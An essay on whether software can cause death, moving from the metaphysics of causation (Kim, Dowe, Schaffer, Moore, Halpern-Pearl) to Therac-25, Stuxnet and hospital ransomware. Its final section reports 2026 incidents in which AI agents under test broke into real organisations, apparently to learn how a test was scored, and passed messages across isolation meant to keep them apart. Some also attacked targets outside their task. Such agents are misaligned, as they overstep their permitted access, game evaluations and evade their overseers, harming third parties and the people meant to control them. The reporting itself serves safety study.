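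Sarma's premise that a system trained to maximise a score must go on maximising one when it runs is the easiest to test by experiment. Researchers could offer a model increasingly large benefits for doing something it normally refuses to do, and record whether its refusals weaken. They could also look inside the model for a mechanism that stops the rest of the process without weighing the benefits, and disable it to see whether the refusals disappear. The first experiment would also work on people, some of whom would probably give in if the benefit were large enough.

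## Whether a cause must touch what it harms

The arguments about blame mostly presuppose that a program could cause a patient's death. One may doubt this because it seems a cause must somehow reach what it harms, and it is not obvious how something without a body can.

### Souls and the problem of contact

The best-known form of this doubt is about souls. Descartes held that the human soul is a thinking substance that takes up no space but can move the body. The *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2009), in Jonathan Bennett's translation, opens with a letter of May 1643 in which Elisabeth of Bohemia asks how this is possible. She reasons that how a thing moves depends on how much it is pushed, how it is pushed, and the surface and shape of whatever pushes it. A push requires contact, and only something that takes up space has a surface and a shape, so a soul of this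 kind seems unable to move anything.

Descartes replied that Elisabeth was trying to understand the soul with a notion that suits only bodies. He thought we have a separate basic notion of the union of soul and body, and that it is a mistake to picture a soul moving an arm as one stone moves another. He compared this with how people who think of weight as a real thing inside a rock easily conceive of it moving the rock downwards, without imagining one surface pressing on another. But Descartes denied that weight is a thing of this kind, so the comparison shows at most that people can imagine movement without contact. Elisabeth answered in June that she would find it easier to grant the soul matter and extension than to accept that an immaterial soul could move a body.

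Her objection assumes that bodies move only when something pushes them, which later physics gave reason to doubt. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's version, which he called the pairing problem, does not need this assumption. In *Arguments against Substance Dualism, Part 2*, Brenner (2024) thinks it is the best way to make the case against immaterial causes.

Spackman (2013) summarises Kim's example. Two guns fire at the same moment and a person dies. We can find out which gun killed him by looking at where each gun was in relation to him. Now suppose that two souls, X and Y, perform the same act of will at the same moment, and someone's arm rises. If neither soul has a location, no path leads from either to the arm, and neither is closer to it. It is hard to find out which soul moved the arm and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* emphasises, it is also hard to see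 what would *make* it true that X moved it and Y did not.

In a passage quoted in *Arguments against dualism* (Speaks, 2006), Kim concludes that causal relations between physical things "appear to depend crucially on their spatiotemporal relations to each other". Speaks mentions two possible replies. Souls might have locations even though they are immaterial, or Kim might be wrong to exclude action at a distance, which some interpretations of quantum mechanics accept. Unlike a believer in souls, someone who believes that software can cause things needs neither reply.

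### Why the objection does not reach software

Suppose the hospital runs two identical copies of its oxygen program, one on a server in the east wing and one in the west wing. Both copies send the same command at the same moment, and a single valve closes. An engineer can still find out which copy closed it by following the cable from the valve back to one of the servers, which is how we would settle the case of the two guns.

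Each running copy of the program is a state of particular chips, so it has the extension that Elisabeth found missing in the soul and the location that Kim's souls lack. If the hospital rents computing power from a data centre abroad, the path to the valve is longer and the operators may move the program between machines, but it still has a physical location whenever it runs.

The word "program" can also mean the code itself, a string of digits that anyone could write down. In this sense, a program has no location. It is abstract, like a novel, and stays the same however many copies exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) describes an argument that abstract things cannot be causes because they cannot push anything. Bennett, who translated Elisabeth's letters, rejected this argument in his own work on causation. He held that facts can be causes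 even though they cannot behave "like elbows in the ribs", because the elbows do the pushing. Likewise, a fact about the code can explain why the valve closed, even though electricity moved it.

Another objection is that if the electricity is enough to close the valve, perhaps the hardware caused it to close and the program contributed nothing. Philosophers call this the exclusion problem, and they usually raise it about minds and brains. If the state of someone's brain is enough to make her arm rise, her decision seems to contribute nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* discusses whether the problem extends to sciences such as biology, geology and economics. If it does, the same reasoning would show that no infection has ever killed anyone, because the molecules involved were enough to cause each death.

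It is more sensible to treat the program as an arrangement of the hardware than as a separate, competing cause. The same server would have left the valve open if it had been running different code, so someone who explains why the valve closed without mentioning the program leaves out what an engineer would need to change.

### Connection and dependence

There is little doubt that the program can close the valve. But a closed valve sends nothing to the patient, so whether the program can cause the patient's death depends on whether a cause must send something to what it harms.

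Some philosophers hold that causes and effects must have a physical connection. Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, defends a theory that he and Wesley Salmon developed, which has two parts:

1. A causal process is the path through space and time of an object that possesses a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum.
2. A causal interaction is a crossing of two such paths in which the objects exchange a conserved quantity.

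If someone throws a rock through a window, the rock carries momentum from the hand to the glass and transfers some of it on impact. This process and interaction connect the throw to the breakage, so the throw caused the breakage.

Others hold that an effect must *depend* on its cause. In the simplest version, which lawyers call the but-for test, C caused E if both happened and E would not have happened without C. David Lewis based a theory of causation on this test and added that C is also a cause if a chain of such dependences leads from C to E. James Woodward explains dependence through interventions. An intervention on C changes C without affecting E by any other route, as when an experimenter flips a single switch, and C is a cause of E if some intervention on C would change E. None of these accounts requires anything to pass from C to E.

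The two approaches agree about the broken window but disagree about cases where something does not happen. Dowe begins with a morning on which he did not throw a rock through the window across the road. The window would have broken if he had thrown the rock, so on the simplest dependence theory he caused it not to break. On his own theory he did not cause this, because no process linked him to the window.

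Dowe's verdict seems right for the window, and dependence theories generate many similar cases. In one of his examples, a person "caused" the death of some penguins by failing to hire a plane, fly to the Antarctic and stop a shark attack. Connection theories exclude such causes, but they also exclude much that we ordinarily regard as killing, as the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has argued in several papers.

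### Two bombs and a gun

Schaffer compares two bombs that look the same from outside. In one, pressing the button sends an electric current to the explosive and sets it off. In the other, a current is already keeping the explosive from going off, and pressing the button sets it off by cutting that current.

Suppose pressing a button sets off a bomb, either by sending a current to the explosive or by cutting a current that was preventing the explosion. The explosion depends on the button press equally in both cases, so a dependence theory counts the press as a cause in both. A connection theory counts it only in the first, because cutting the current passes nothing to the explosive. The second case is an example of causation by disconnection, in which something causes an effect by removing what was preventing it. It would be odd for the outcome of a murder trial to depend on which bomb the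 defendant used, particularly if he did not know how it was wired.

A hospital might have the same two kinds of wiring. Some valves have a motor that shuts them when a command arrives. In others, an electric current holds the valve open against a spring, and the program closes the valve by switching the current off. On a connection theory, the program causes the motorised valve to close but not the spring-loaded one, though nobody investigating a patient's death would regard this difference as important.

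In *Causation by Disconnection*, Schaffer (2000) argues that disconnection is a general type of causation rather than an oddity of certain devices. His most striking example is an ordinary shooting, in which three stages work by removing an obstacle or a supply. The gunman's nerves make his finger muscle contract by removing a protein that blocks the muscle's filaments from binding to each other. His finger fires the gun by moving a catch that holds back a spring. The bullet damages the victim's heart, and the victim dies because blood no longer carries oxygen to his brain.

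The gunman does transmit energy part of the way, since the bullet flies through the air and strikes the victim. But being struck is not the same as dying, and no unbroken process of the required kind connects the gunman's decision to the death. If a cause must be connected to its effect in this way, people who shoot others through the heart do not cause their deaths. This is hard to believe, so a connection theory is a poor basis for denying that the oxygen program can kill.

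### Quasi-causation

Dowe accepts that disconnections are not, strictly speaking, causes. He offers quasi-causation as a substitute and defines it through causation that *would* have taken place. Preventing something means interfering with a process that would otherwise have caused it. An omission quasi-causes an outcome if some process caused the outcome and the omitted act would have prevented it by interfering with that process.

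In the hospital, the patient's cells keep using up the oxygen in the blood, and this process ends in death. A flow of oxygen from the wall would have interfered with the process and prevented the death, so the lack of oxygen quasi-causes the death. By closing the valve, the program prevented the flow that would have prevented the death, which Dowe treats as a more complex kind of quasi-causation.

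This gives the program little defence, because Dowe puts drowning in the same category. A man who holds a woman's head under water for five minutes only quasi-causes her death, because he stops her getting oxygen. Dowe suggests that smoking may harm the heart in the same way, by blocking the normal processes that keep diseased cells in check. He thinks such cases are so common, and so hard to tell from causation proper, that it is practical to treat the two alike. He says that quasi-causation arguably tracks moral responsibility just as causation does, and that the difference matters only in metaphysics.

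Dowe is not troubled that this conflicts with the way people talk. People also say that the sun rises, and astronomers can explain why, although it is the earth that turns. Whether the comparison helps him depends on what his distinction explains. The earth's movement explains much more than sunrises. The distinction between causation and quasi-causation explains why it sounds wrong to say that Dowe caused the window not to break, but not why drowning someone sounds like causing her death. To explain that, Dowe must add that people cannot easily tell the two relations apart.

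Anyone who uses Dowe's theory to excuse software must therefore also excuse the man at the water's edge. Although his hands are on his victim the whole time, on Dowe's theory his relation to her death is of the same general kind as the program's.

### Beheading and degrees of closeness

The legal philosopher Michael Moore also denies that absences can be causes, but he cares more than Dowe about the consequences for responsibility. Schaffer (2012) objects in *Disconnection and Responsibility* that Moore must then deny that beheading someone can cause their death. The axe touches the neck, but the victim dies because blood stops flowing to the brain, and on Moore's view an absence of blood flow cannot be a cause.

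Moore (2012), in *Four Friendly Critics*, replies that beheadings do cause deaths, but admits that some other disconnections do not cause what follows from them. He says the difference depends on how close the state that the act brings about is to the harm, or to whatever causes the harm. A severed neck is very close to death. He concedes that he has no satisfying account of closeness, and takes some comfort that Thomas Nagel relied for a time on a similar notion without an account of it.

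It is unclear what Moore's view implies for the oxygen program. A patient who cannot survive without the supply will die within minutes of the valve closing, which is slower than a beheading but much faster than the illness that follows when someone shuts down a town's water treatment. Still, closeness in this sense depends on how directly the lack of oxygen leads to death, not on whether whoever caused the lack had hands or was in the same room.

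According to Schaffer, Moore's view allows responsibility to rest on either causation or mere dependence, so people can be responsible for a harm they did not cause. Schaffer thinks this is too permissive, because two events can seem to depend on each other when they are only effects of a common cause. Suppose one faulty command closes the valve and turns off a light at the nurses' desk. The light going out did not kill the patient, even if the patient would have lived had the light stayed on. A theory of dependence has to exclude this reasoning, and Woodward does so by asking what would happen if someone intervened on the light alone.

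### HAL and the sleeping crew

When HAL shuts down the life support of the three hibernating astronauts, nothing that could injure them travels from HAL to their bodies. Their deaths still depend on what HAL did, because the astronauts would have gone on sleeping if it had left the equipment alone. HAL therefore caused the deaths on a dependence theory and quasi-caused them on Dowe's.

HAL attacks Frank Poole with a small spacecraft that it controls. Poole seems to die from lack of air, since the film shows him drifting away and struggling with his air hose. HAL passed energy to his suit and hose, but if he suffocated, his death involved a disconnection, just as the sleepers' deaths did. Dowe would then have to say that HAL quasi-caused all four deaths.

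Moore raises a complication that could matter for HAL. In the 1894 Alabama case *State v. Tally*, a judge stopped a telegram warning a man named Ross that the Skeltons were coming to attack him, and the Skeltons shot Ross. Moore considers the judge less responsible than the Skeltons. He then imagines that the judge had sent the warning himself, then changed his mind and stopped it. In that case, Moore thinks, the judge would be no more responsible than anyone else who could have saved Ross and did nothing, because he would only have withdrawn his own help.

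Suppose the life support runs only while HAL keeps sending it a signal, and HAL stops. By Moore's reasoning, HAL has withdrawn its own help and has merely allowed the astronauts to die. This seems a bad excuse. The astronauts went into hibernation relying on HAL to keep them alive, as a patient under anaesthetic relies on the anaesthetist, and an anaesthetist who changed his mind and stopped the ventilator would face serious blame. The most natural explanation is that he had a duty to continue. People can have such duties whether or not stopping counts as a cause, and however the ventilator is wired.

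### A valve with a backup

Dependence theories have their own problem when a backup cause would have produced the same effect. Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, calls this redundant causation. Yablo (2000), in *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, calls the backup causes "understudies".

Suppose that the hospital wants to protect the reserve in its oxygen tank. Program A is supposed to close certain valves when the level falls too low, and program B checks on A and closes them if A has not. One night A closes the valve to an occupied bed and the patient dies. We can describe the case with three variables:

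- A is 1 if program A closes the valve, and 0 if it does not.
- B is 1 if program B closes the valve, and 0 if it does not. Since B acts only when A does not, B = 1 − A.
- D is 1 if the patient dies, and 0 if the patient lives. The patient dies if either program closes the valve, so D = max(A, B).

In fact A closed the valve, so A = 1, B = 0 and D = 1. To apply the but-for test, we set A to 0, which makes B = 1 − 0 = 1 and D = max(0, 1) = 1. The patient dies anyway, so A fails the test. B cannot have caused the death either, because it never sent a command. The but-for test therefore implies that neither program caused the death, even though A closed the valve.

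Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a better test in 2005. Roughly, it lets us hold some of the other variables fixed while we change the suspected cause and see whether the effect changes. Here we hold B at its actual value of 0 and set A to 0. D is then max(0, 0) = 0, and the patient lives. Because the death depends on A when we hold B fixed, A is a cause.

| Situation | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
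| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A leaves the valve open and B responds | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A leaves the valve open and someone keeps B idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test does not make B a cause. If we change B from 0 to 1, the patient still dies, whatever value A has.

An engineer could produce the situation in the last row of the table by unplugging B, even though B's instructions rule it out by making B act whenever A does not. The situation is worth considering because B did nothing that night, and keeping it idle shows whether A's own route to the valve was enough to make a difference. The but-for test mixes up that question with whether the patient would have been safe without A. The patient would not have been safe, and the hospital ought to worry about that, but it does not clear A.

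Lewis's original solution was to look for a chain of dependence. Once A has sent its command, B has already stood down, so the death depends on the signal in the wire, and the signal depends on A. This gives the right answer here, but it assumes that a cause of a cause is always a cause, and both Yablo and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy report cases against that assumption. In one, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused his survival, but it would be strange to say that the boulder caused him to survive. Under Halpern and Pearl's test, the boulder isn't a cause of his survival, because if we hold the ducking fixed and take away the boulder, he still survives.

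Lewis later replaced simple dependence with influence. Schaffer explains in *Causation, influence, and effluence* that C influences E, roughly, if small changes in C would make a difference to E. If A had sent its command five minutes later, with B still waiting, the patient would have died about five minutes later, so A influenced the death. Schaffer argues that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation, and that the missing ingredient is physical connection. His attack on Dowe is therefore not a defence of dependence alone. He thinks a theory combining dependence with physical connection might also handle disconnection.

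Some redundant cases have no single cause. Suppose the hospital removes the rule that makes B wait, and both programs close the valve at the same instant. Either closing would have been enough alone, so the but-for test counts neither program as a cause, even if the other is held at its actual value of 1. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition also allows us, within limits, to set the other program to 0, and so counts each as a cause. Halpern's later, simpler definition holds variables only at their actual values and counts the two closings together as the cause. Under either definition, the death still has a cause after a second program is added.

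The equations have no terms for energy, contact or bodies. They would be the same if A and B were two nurses with their hands on the valve, and the same whether the valve had a motor or a spring. If causation is dependence, then a cause without a body raises no special difficulty. If causation is connection, then software causes injuries when its commands set in motion a machine that strikes or burns someone, provided that no disconnection breaks the route, and quasi-causes them when it cuts off something that people need. But people kill in both of these ways too, so the distinction does not separate agents with bodies from those without.

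### The cause that people single out

The program can be *a* cause of the death without being *the* cause. Dowe traces this point to John Stuart Mill. When someone sets off an explosion by striking a match, the oxygen in the room is as necessary as the match, but we call the striking the cause and the oxygen a background condition. Halpern and Pearl's test, like the NESS test, can produce a long list of causes, which might include the purchase of the program.

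What people single out from such a list depends partly on their interests (Dowe mentions knowledge, intention, duties of care and remoteness) and partly on what they regard as normal. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré emphasised normality in their work on causation in the law, and some philosophers now build it into the definition of causation by adding a list of default states. These defaults could answer Dowe's challenge to his opponents to explain why his not throwing a rock does not seem to be a cause of a window staying whole. Windows normally stay whole and people normally don't throw rocks at them, so neither fact needs a cause.

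Dependence theorists can treat the penguins the same way. Their deaths depended on the person who stayed at home, but nobody expects people to patrol the Antarctic. A ward nurse who ignored an oxygen alarm is in a different position, because hospitals expect nurses to respond to alarms. Lawyers also pay particular attention to free human choices that come between an earlier event and the harm.

People's judgment of what caused a harm can change with what is normal, even when the physical mechanism stays the same. If the program closes the valve of a bed that everyone knows is occupied, most people will say its command caused the death. Now suppose the program closes that valve every night because the bed is always empty, as the staff know. One evening a doctor puts a patient there without telling anyone. The program sends the same command through the same wire and the patient dies in the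 same way, but people will say the doctor's mistake caused the death, even though the program's command is still one of the causes.

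## Physical harm through machines and networks

The oxygen program is imaginary, but real software has injured people and broken machinery by running dangerous devices, getting into the controls of someone else's equipment, and shutting down services that people depended on. Showing that software caused the harm is easiest when it ran the device, because engineers can often reproduce what happened. It is hardest when a service failed, because some of the people who depend on a hospital would have died even if the service had kept running.

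### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited made the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Some of the patients died and others suffered serious injuries.

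The machine treated tumours near the skin with a beam of electrons. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam with about a hundred times the current at a metal target, which turned the beam into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the stronger beam came on without the target in place, it struck the patient directly.

The previous model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, mechanical and electrical devices that keep the beam off unless the machine is in a safe state. They worked independently of the software. The manufacturer left some of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to make those checks instead.

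In March 1986 the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then quickly corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the program missed any correction made in that time. The screen showed the electron treatment she wanted, but the machine kept some of its X-ray settings. It fired, stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". Operators saw many such messages and had come to think them harmless, so she told the machine to proceed, and it fired again while the patient was trying to get up. He had been prescribed 180 rads of radiation. Later estimates put the dose he received at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months later. In April the same thing happened to a second man at the hospital, who died within three weeks.

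The evidence that the software caused these two overdoses is very strong. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction at first. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then found that it depended on how fast she typed, and with practice they could reproduce it at will. When the engineers typed as quickly, they got an overdose too. This evidence fits Woodward's account of causation, since changing the typing speed produced the overdose.

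The Therac-20's program contained the same fault, and operators sometimes triggered it, but the machine's interlocks cut the power and the worst result was a blown fuse. The fault could hurt people only because the newer Therac-25 lacked those interlocks. Under the NESS test, both the fault and the missing interlocks were causes of the deaths in Tyler.

A different fault caused a patient in Yakima, Washington, to receive an overdose in January 1987. The program's counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped a check on the equipment's position whenever the counter was at zero. The patient already had terminal cancer and died that April, so it was uncertain how much the overdose had shortened his life.

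There is less evidence about some of the earlier accidents. After a woman in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose in July 1985, the manufacturer suspected a faulty switch but could never reproduce the failure. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how the manufacturer developed and tested the software is incomplete.

Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 accidents unusual because they involved coding errors. In most accidents involving computers, the program follows its specification, but the specification leaves something out, such as a situation nobody considered. The death in the usually empty hospital bed would be an accident of this more common kind.

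The accidents seem to show the need for hardware interlocks. Thirty years later, in her retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson found that many engineers had great confidence in software, and that software often controlled the hardware backups they still used. Such backups are less independent than the Therac-20's interlocks were, because one software error might disable both the backup and the machine's normal checks.

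### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Unlike the faults in the Therac-25, which were mistakes, Stuxnet was written to break machinery. Security researchers discovered this malicious program in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility. The program spread through many ordinary computers without damaging them, because it acted only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, the small computers that run motors, pumps and valves. The arrangement matched the one at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges separate uranium gas by spinning it very fast.

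The plant's control network had no direct connection to the internet, so someone probably carried the program in on a portable device, perhaps without knowing it. Once the program reached the controllers, it changed how the centrifuges ran while the operators' screens kept showing normal readings. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, analyses the design in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). Stuxnet's developers had no equipment of their own at Natanz, so the program used the plant's controllers and motors as its effectors, much as an intruder on the hospital's network might use the oxygen valves.

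The evidence that Stuxnet broke centrifuges is good but indirect. Analysts could work out from the code what it would do to centrifuges. International inspectors regularly visited Iran's Natanz plant and counted its machines. David Albright, Paul Brannan and Christina Walrond used the inspectors' reports in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) to conclude that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said in November 2010 that software had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges.

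However, Iran's centrifuges often broke without sabotage, so it is not clear how many of the thousand were destroyed by Stuxnet. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka thought the evidence of serious damage was inconclusive and pointed out that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium kept growing.

A 2007 test at the Idaho National Laboratory gives firmer evidence than Natanz that commands sent over a network can wreck a machine. Researchers wrecked a large diesel generator this way. They knew the generator's condition and exactly what commands they had sent, whereas the analysts of Natanz had to infer the cause from a count of broken parts. No injuries at Natanz ever came to light, but industrial controllers also run chemical plants and water supplies, where a similar failure could hurt people.

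### The patient diverted from Düsseldorf

Ransomware is software that attackers use to lock an organisation out of its computers and demand payment to restore access. It harms hospital patients mainly through causation by disconnection, because it cuts staff off from the systems they use to care for patients. To prove that an attack killed a particular patient, an investigator has to show that the patient would have lived longer if the computers had kept working.

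In September 2020 ransomware disabled about 30 servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital. The attackers left a note on one server asking Heinrich Heine University, to which the hospital belongs, to contact them. The German broadcaster DW reported that state authorities thought the attackers had probably not meant to hit the hospital. The attack cut the hospital off from the ambulance network, so an ambulance took a critically ill woman to Wuppertal instead. According to The Local, the longer journey delayed her treatment by an hour, and she died shortly afterwards.

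Prosecutors in Cologne opened a manslaughter investigation into what the *New York Times* called the first known death from a cyberattack. But the chief public prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, concluded that the delay was "of no relevance to the final outcome" (Fortune, 2020). Christoph Hebbecker, of the same office, confirmed to TechTarget that the prosecutors could not establish a causal link and had closed the homicide case.

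Hartmann's statement is stronger than Hebbecker's. If the delay made no difference, the woman would have died at about the same time in Düsseldorf, and the attack fails the but-for test. Hebbecker's statement leaves open the possibility that the delay made a difference nobody could prove. Either way, this is not a confirmed death from a cyberattack, though writers still cite it as an example. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) repeats the news reports of the death in its introduction without mentioning the prosecutors' findings.

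The finding concerns only the cause of this woman's death. An hour's delay could easily have killed someone with a treatable injury, and the attackers could not have known who would be in the ambulance. They may have been just as reckless as if the delay had killed her.

### The Synnovis attack

On 3 June 2024 the criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and doctors' surgeries in south-east London. Hospitals postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack continues to disrupt healthcare in London nearly two years later* (2026).

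Managers confirmed nearly 600 incidents after the NHS cyberattack, and patient care suffered in 170 of them. They classed the harm as low in 155 cases, moderate in 14 and severe in one, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* (2025). Data that Bloomberg News had obtained some months earlier differ slightly, showing long-term or permanent damage in at least two cases, as reported in Claims Journal's *NHS Cyberattack in UK Inflicted Long-Term Harm on Patient Health* (2025). The two counts may have used different definitions.

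One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. The trust that runs the hospital investigated and found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Its spokesperson declined to describe the other factors, citing patient confidentiality (The Record, *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS*, 2025). The trust later said it could not determine whether the attack had directly affected the outcome.

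A delay can be a contributing factor in this sense and still fail the but-for test. Perhaps a timely test result would have led the doctors to start a treatment that would have saved the patient. Or perhaps the patient would have died anyway, and the investigators listed the delay because it was a failure of care that could kill someone else. The trust's public statements are compatible with both.

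Nick Woodier of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates accidents in English health care, told The Record that people and technology interact in hospitals in ways that are very difficult to disentangle. He said safety science therefore focuses on contribution rather than direct causation. The NHS guidance similarly advised investigators to avoid the word "cause". Focusing on contribution is a reasonable way to prevent further deaths, but the family may still want to know whether their relative would otherwise have lived.

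The evidence is better here than in Düsseldorf, because a detailed review of the patient's care found that the attack played some part. The Department of Health and Social Care recorded six cyber incidents across the NHS in 2024 and recorded no excess deaths from them, but such a count could easily miss one death in a complicated case.

### Deaths among Medicare patients

With enough records, researchers can detect deaths that investigators cannot prove one at a time. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) estimated how ransomware affects the death rate in American hospitals. They combined their own database of attacks with insurance claims from Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. In an earlier working paper with the same title, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay counted 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

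The obvious approach would be to compare patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients whose stays had ended in the weeks before. But this would be misleading, because anyone who is in hospital on a given day is likely to be having a long stay, and people who stay longer tend to be sicker. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack, and subtracted one difference from the other:

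Effect of the attack = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

- A₁ is the death rate among patients who were in an attacked hospital when the attack began.
- A₀ is the death rate among patients whose stays at that hospital had already ended.
- C₁ and C₀ are the death rates for the same two groups at the comparison hospitals.

In the simplest version of the calculation, which adjusts only for the date, the gap at the comparison hospitals (C₁ − C₀) was 2.77 percentage points. Those hospitals were working normally, so their gap reflects how sick the longer-staying patients were. The gap at the attacked hospitals was 3.95 points, so the attack accounts for 3.95 − 2.77 = 1.18 points.

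When Neprash and colleagues also adjusted for the patients' ages, illnesses and treatment, the estimate rose slightly to 1.27 percentage points, about a third of the sample's average death rate of 3.7 percent. This small change suggests that the attacked hospitals did not just happen to have sicker patients when the attacks began.

The researchers also tried a second comparison group of hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. The table gives the main estimates using each comparison group. Each interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

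| Version | Comparison hospitals | Extra deaths per 100 patients | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper | Others in the same state | 0.77 | −0.05 to 1.59 |
| Working paper | Attacked later | 1.23 | 0.31 to 2.15 |
| Published | Matched, in the same state | 1.27 | 0.41 to 2.13 |
| Published | Attacked later | 1.40 | 0.52 to 2.28 |
| Published, without the two largest attacks | Matched, in the same state | 1.15 | −0.03 to 2.33 |
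| Published, without the two largest attacks | Attacked later | 1.26 | 0.14 to 2.38 |

All six estimates are positive, but two of the intervals just include zero, so those results on their own are compatible with no effect. The six are also not independent, because they use mostly the same attacks. Ransomware probably raises the death rate among patients already in hospital, though the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

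Two further findings suggest that the attacks caused the increase. First, none of the hospital characteristics that the researchers examined consistently predicted when an attack would come, so which patients were there at the time was largely a matter of chance. Second, worse attacks seem to have done more harm. For the 31 attacks in which hospitals turned away ambulances or delayed scheduled care, McGlave and colleagues found an increase of between 1.28 and 1.87 points. Reduced access to imaging may help explain the harm, since a hospital's revenue from X-rays and other scans fell by 44 percent in the first week of an attack, and doctors who cannot get a scan may miss something.

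The main reason for doubt is that the working paper found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. If an attack delays paperwork, dying patients who would have gone home or to a hospice may die in hospital instead, which would raise hospital deaths even if nobody died sooner. Some patients might also have died a few weeks earlier than they otherwise would have. But the 30-day estimate was 0.17 points, with an interval from about −0.8 to 1.2, which includes the paper's 0.77-point estimate for deaths in hospital. The 30-day result is therefore too imprecise to show that the attacks caused no deaths.

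Neprash and colleagues found no clear increase in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals, even though those hospitals took in most of the patients whom the attacked hospitals could not treat. Straw and colleagues cite a worse result from Pham and colleagues, who studied people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. At hospitals near one under attack, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. Both findings could be right, since minutes matter much more in a cardiac arrest than in most hospital stays. But cardiac arrests are uncommon, so the fall probably involves only a small number of patients.

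Straw and colleagues also collected 316 separate harms to patients during cyberattacks, 132 from published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. Their list shows that a disconnection can hurt patients in many ways. For example, some patients missed radiotherapy in the middle of a course of treatment, and doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. The list cannot show how often such harms happen, and many of the posts are unverified.

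Straw and colleagues report that the published Medicare study estimated a total of 69 to 76 deaths, or about one a month. The uncertainty in the estimates also applies to this total. The total excludes patients without traditional Medicare, so deaths among all patients could be higher.

Nobody knows which patients died because of the attacks. If an attack raises the death rate from 3.7 to 5.0 percent, about three quarters of the patients who die during it would have died in hospital anyway. The attack therefore probably did not cause a given patient's death, unless the medical record suggests otherwise. The Medicare study can be right that ransomware kills patients even if prosecutors cannot prove in any single case that it caused the death.

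### What AI agents had done by October 2026

None of the systems in these cases was an autonomous AI agent. The Therac-25's program followed fixed instructions that contained mistakes, Stuxnet's creators chose its target, and criminals launched the ransomware. The cases show that software can cause physical harm, but in each one people had either chosen the route to that harm or overlooked it. An AI agent can work out many of its own steps, and by 2026 some agents had broken into real computer systems without permission.

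The largest known case is the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills, and its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how they came to attack a real company. The research organisation METR published its own investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In METR's view, the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

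Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had misconfigured, and that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported a fourth incident. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

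Researchers can test agents' abilities more safely on simulated networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute described two of these in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). One imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. The other imitates an industrial control system and takes seven. On the company network, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8 with the same amount of computing. On the industrial system, the best models averaged fewer than two steps.

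Those industrial results soon went out of date. The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported in May that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed both attacks in some of its attempts. The industrial attack matters more for physical harm because it takes the same general route as Stuxnet. But the simulated networks had no staff defending them, so an agent that succeeds there might still fail at a real plant.

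The Institute also tested whether agents carry out attacks that nobody asked for. The Next Web reported in September that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested with its safeguards against hacking switched off, attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent. Unrequested attacks are more worrying than a high score on an assigned attack, because someone who gives an agent a harmless task would not expect to have to protect other people's equipment from it.

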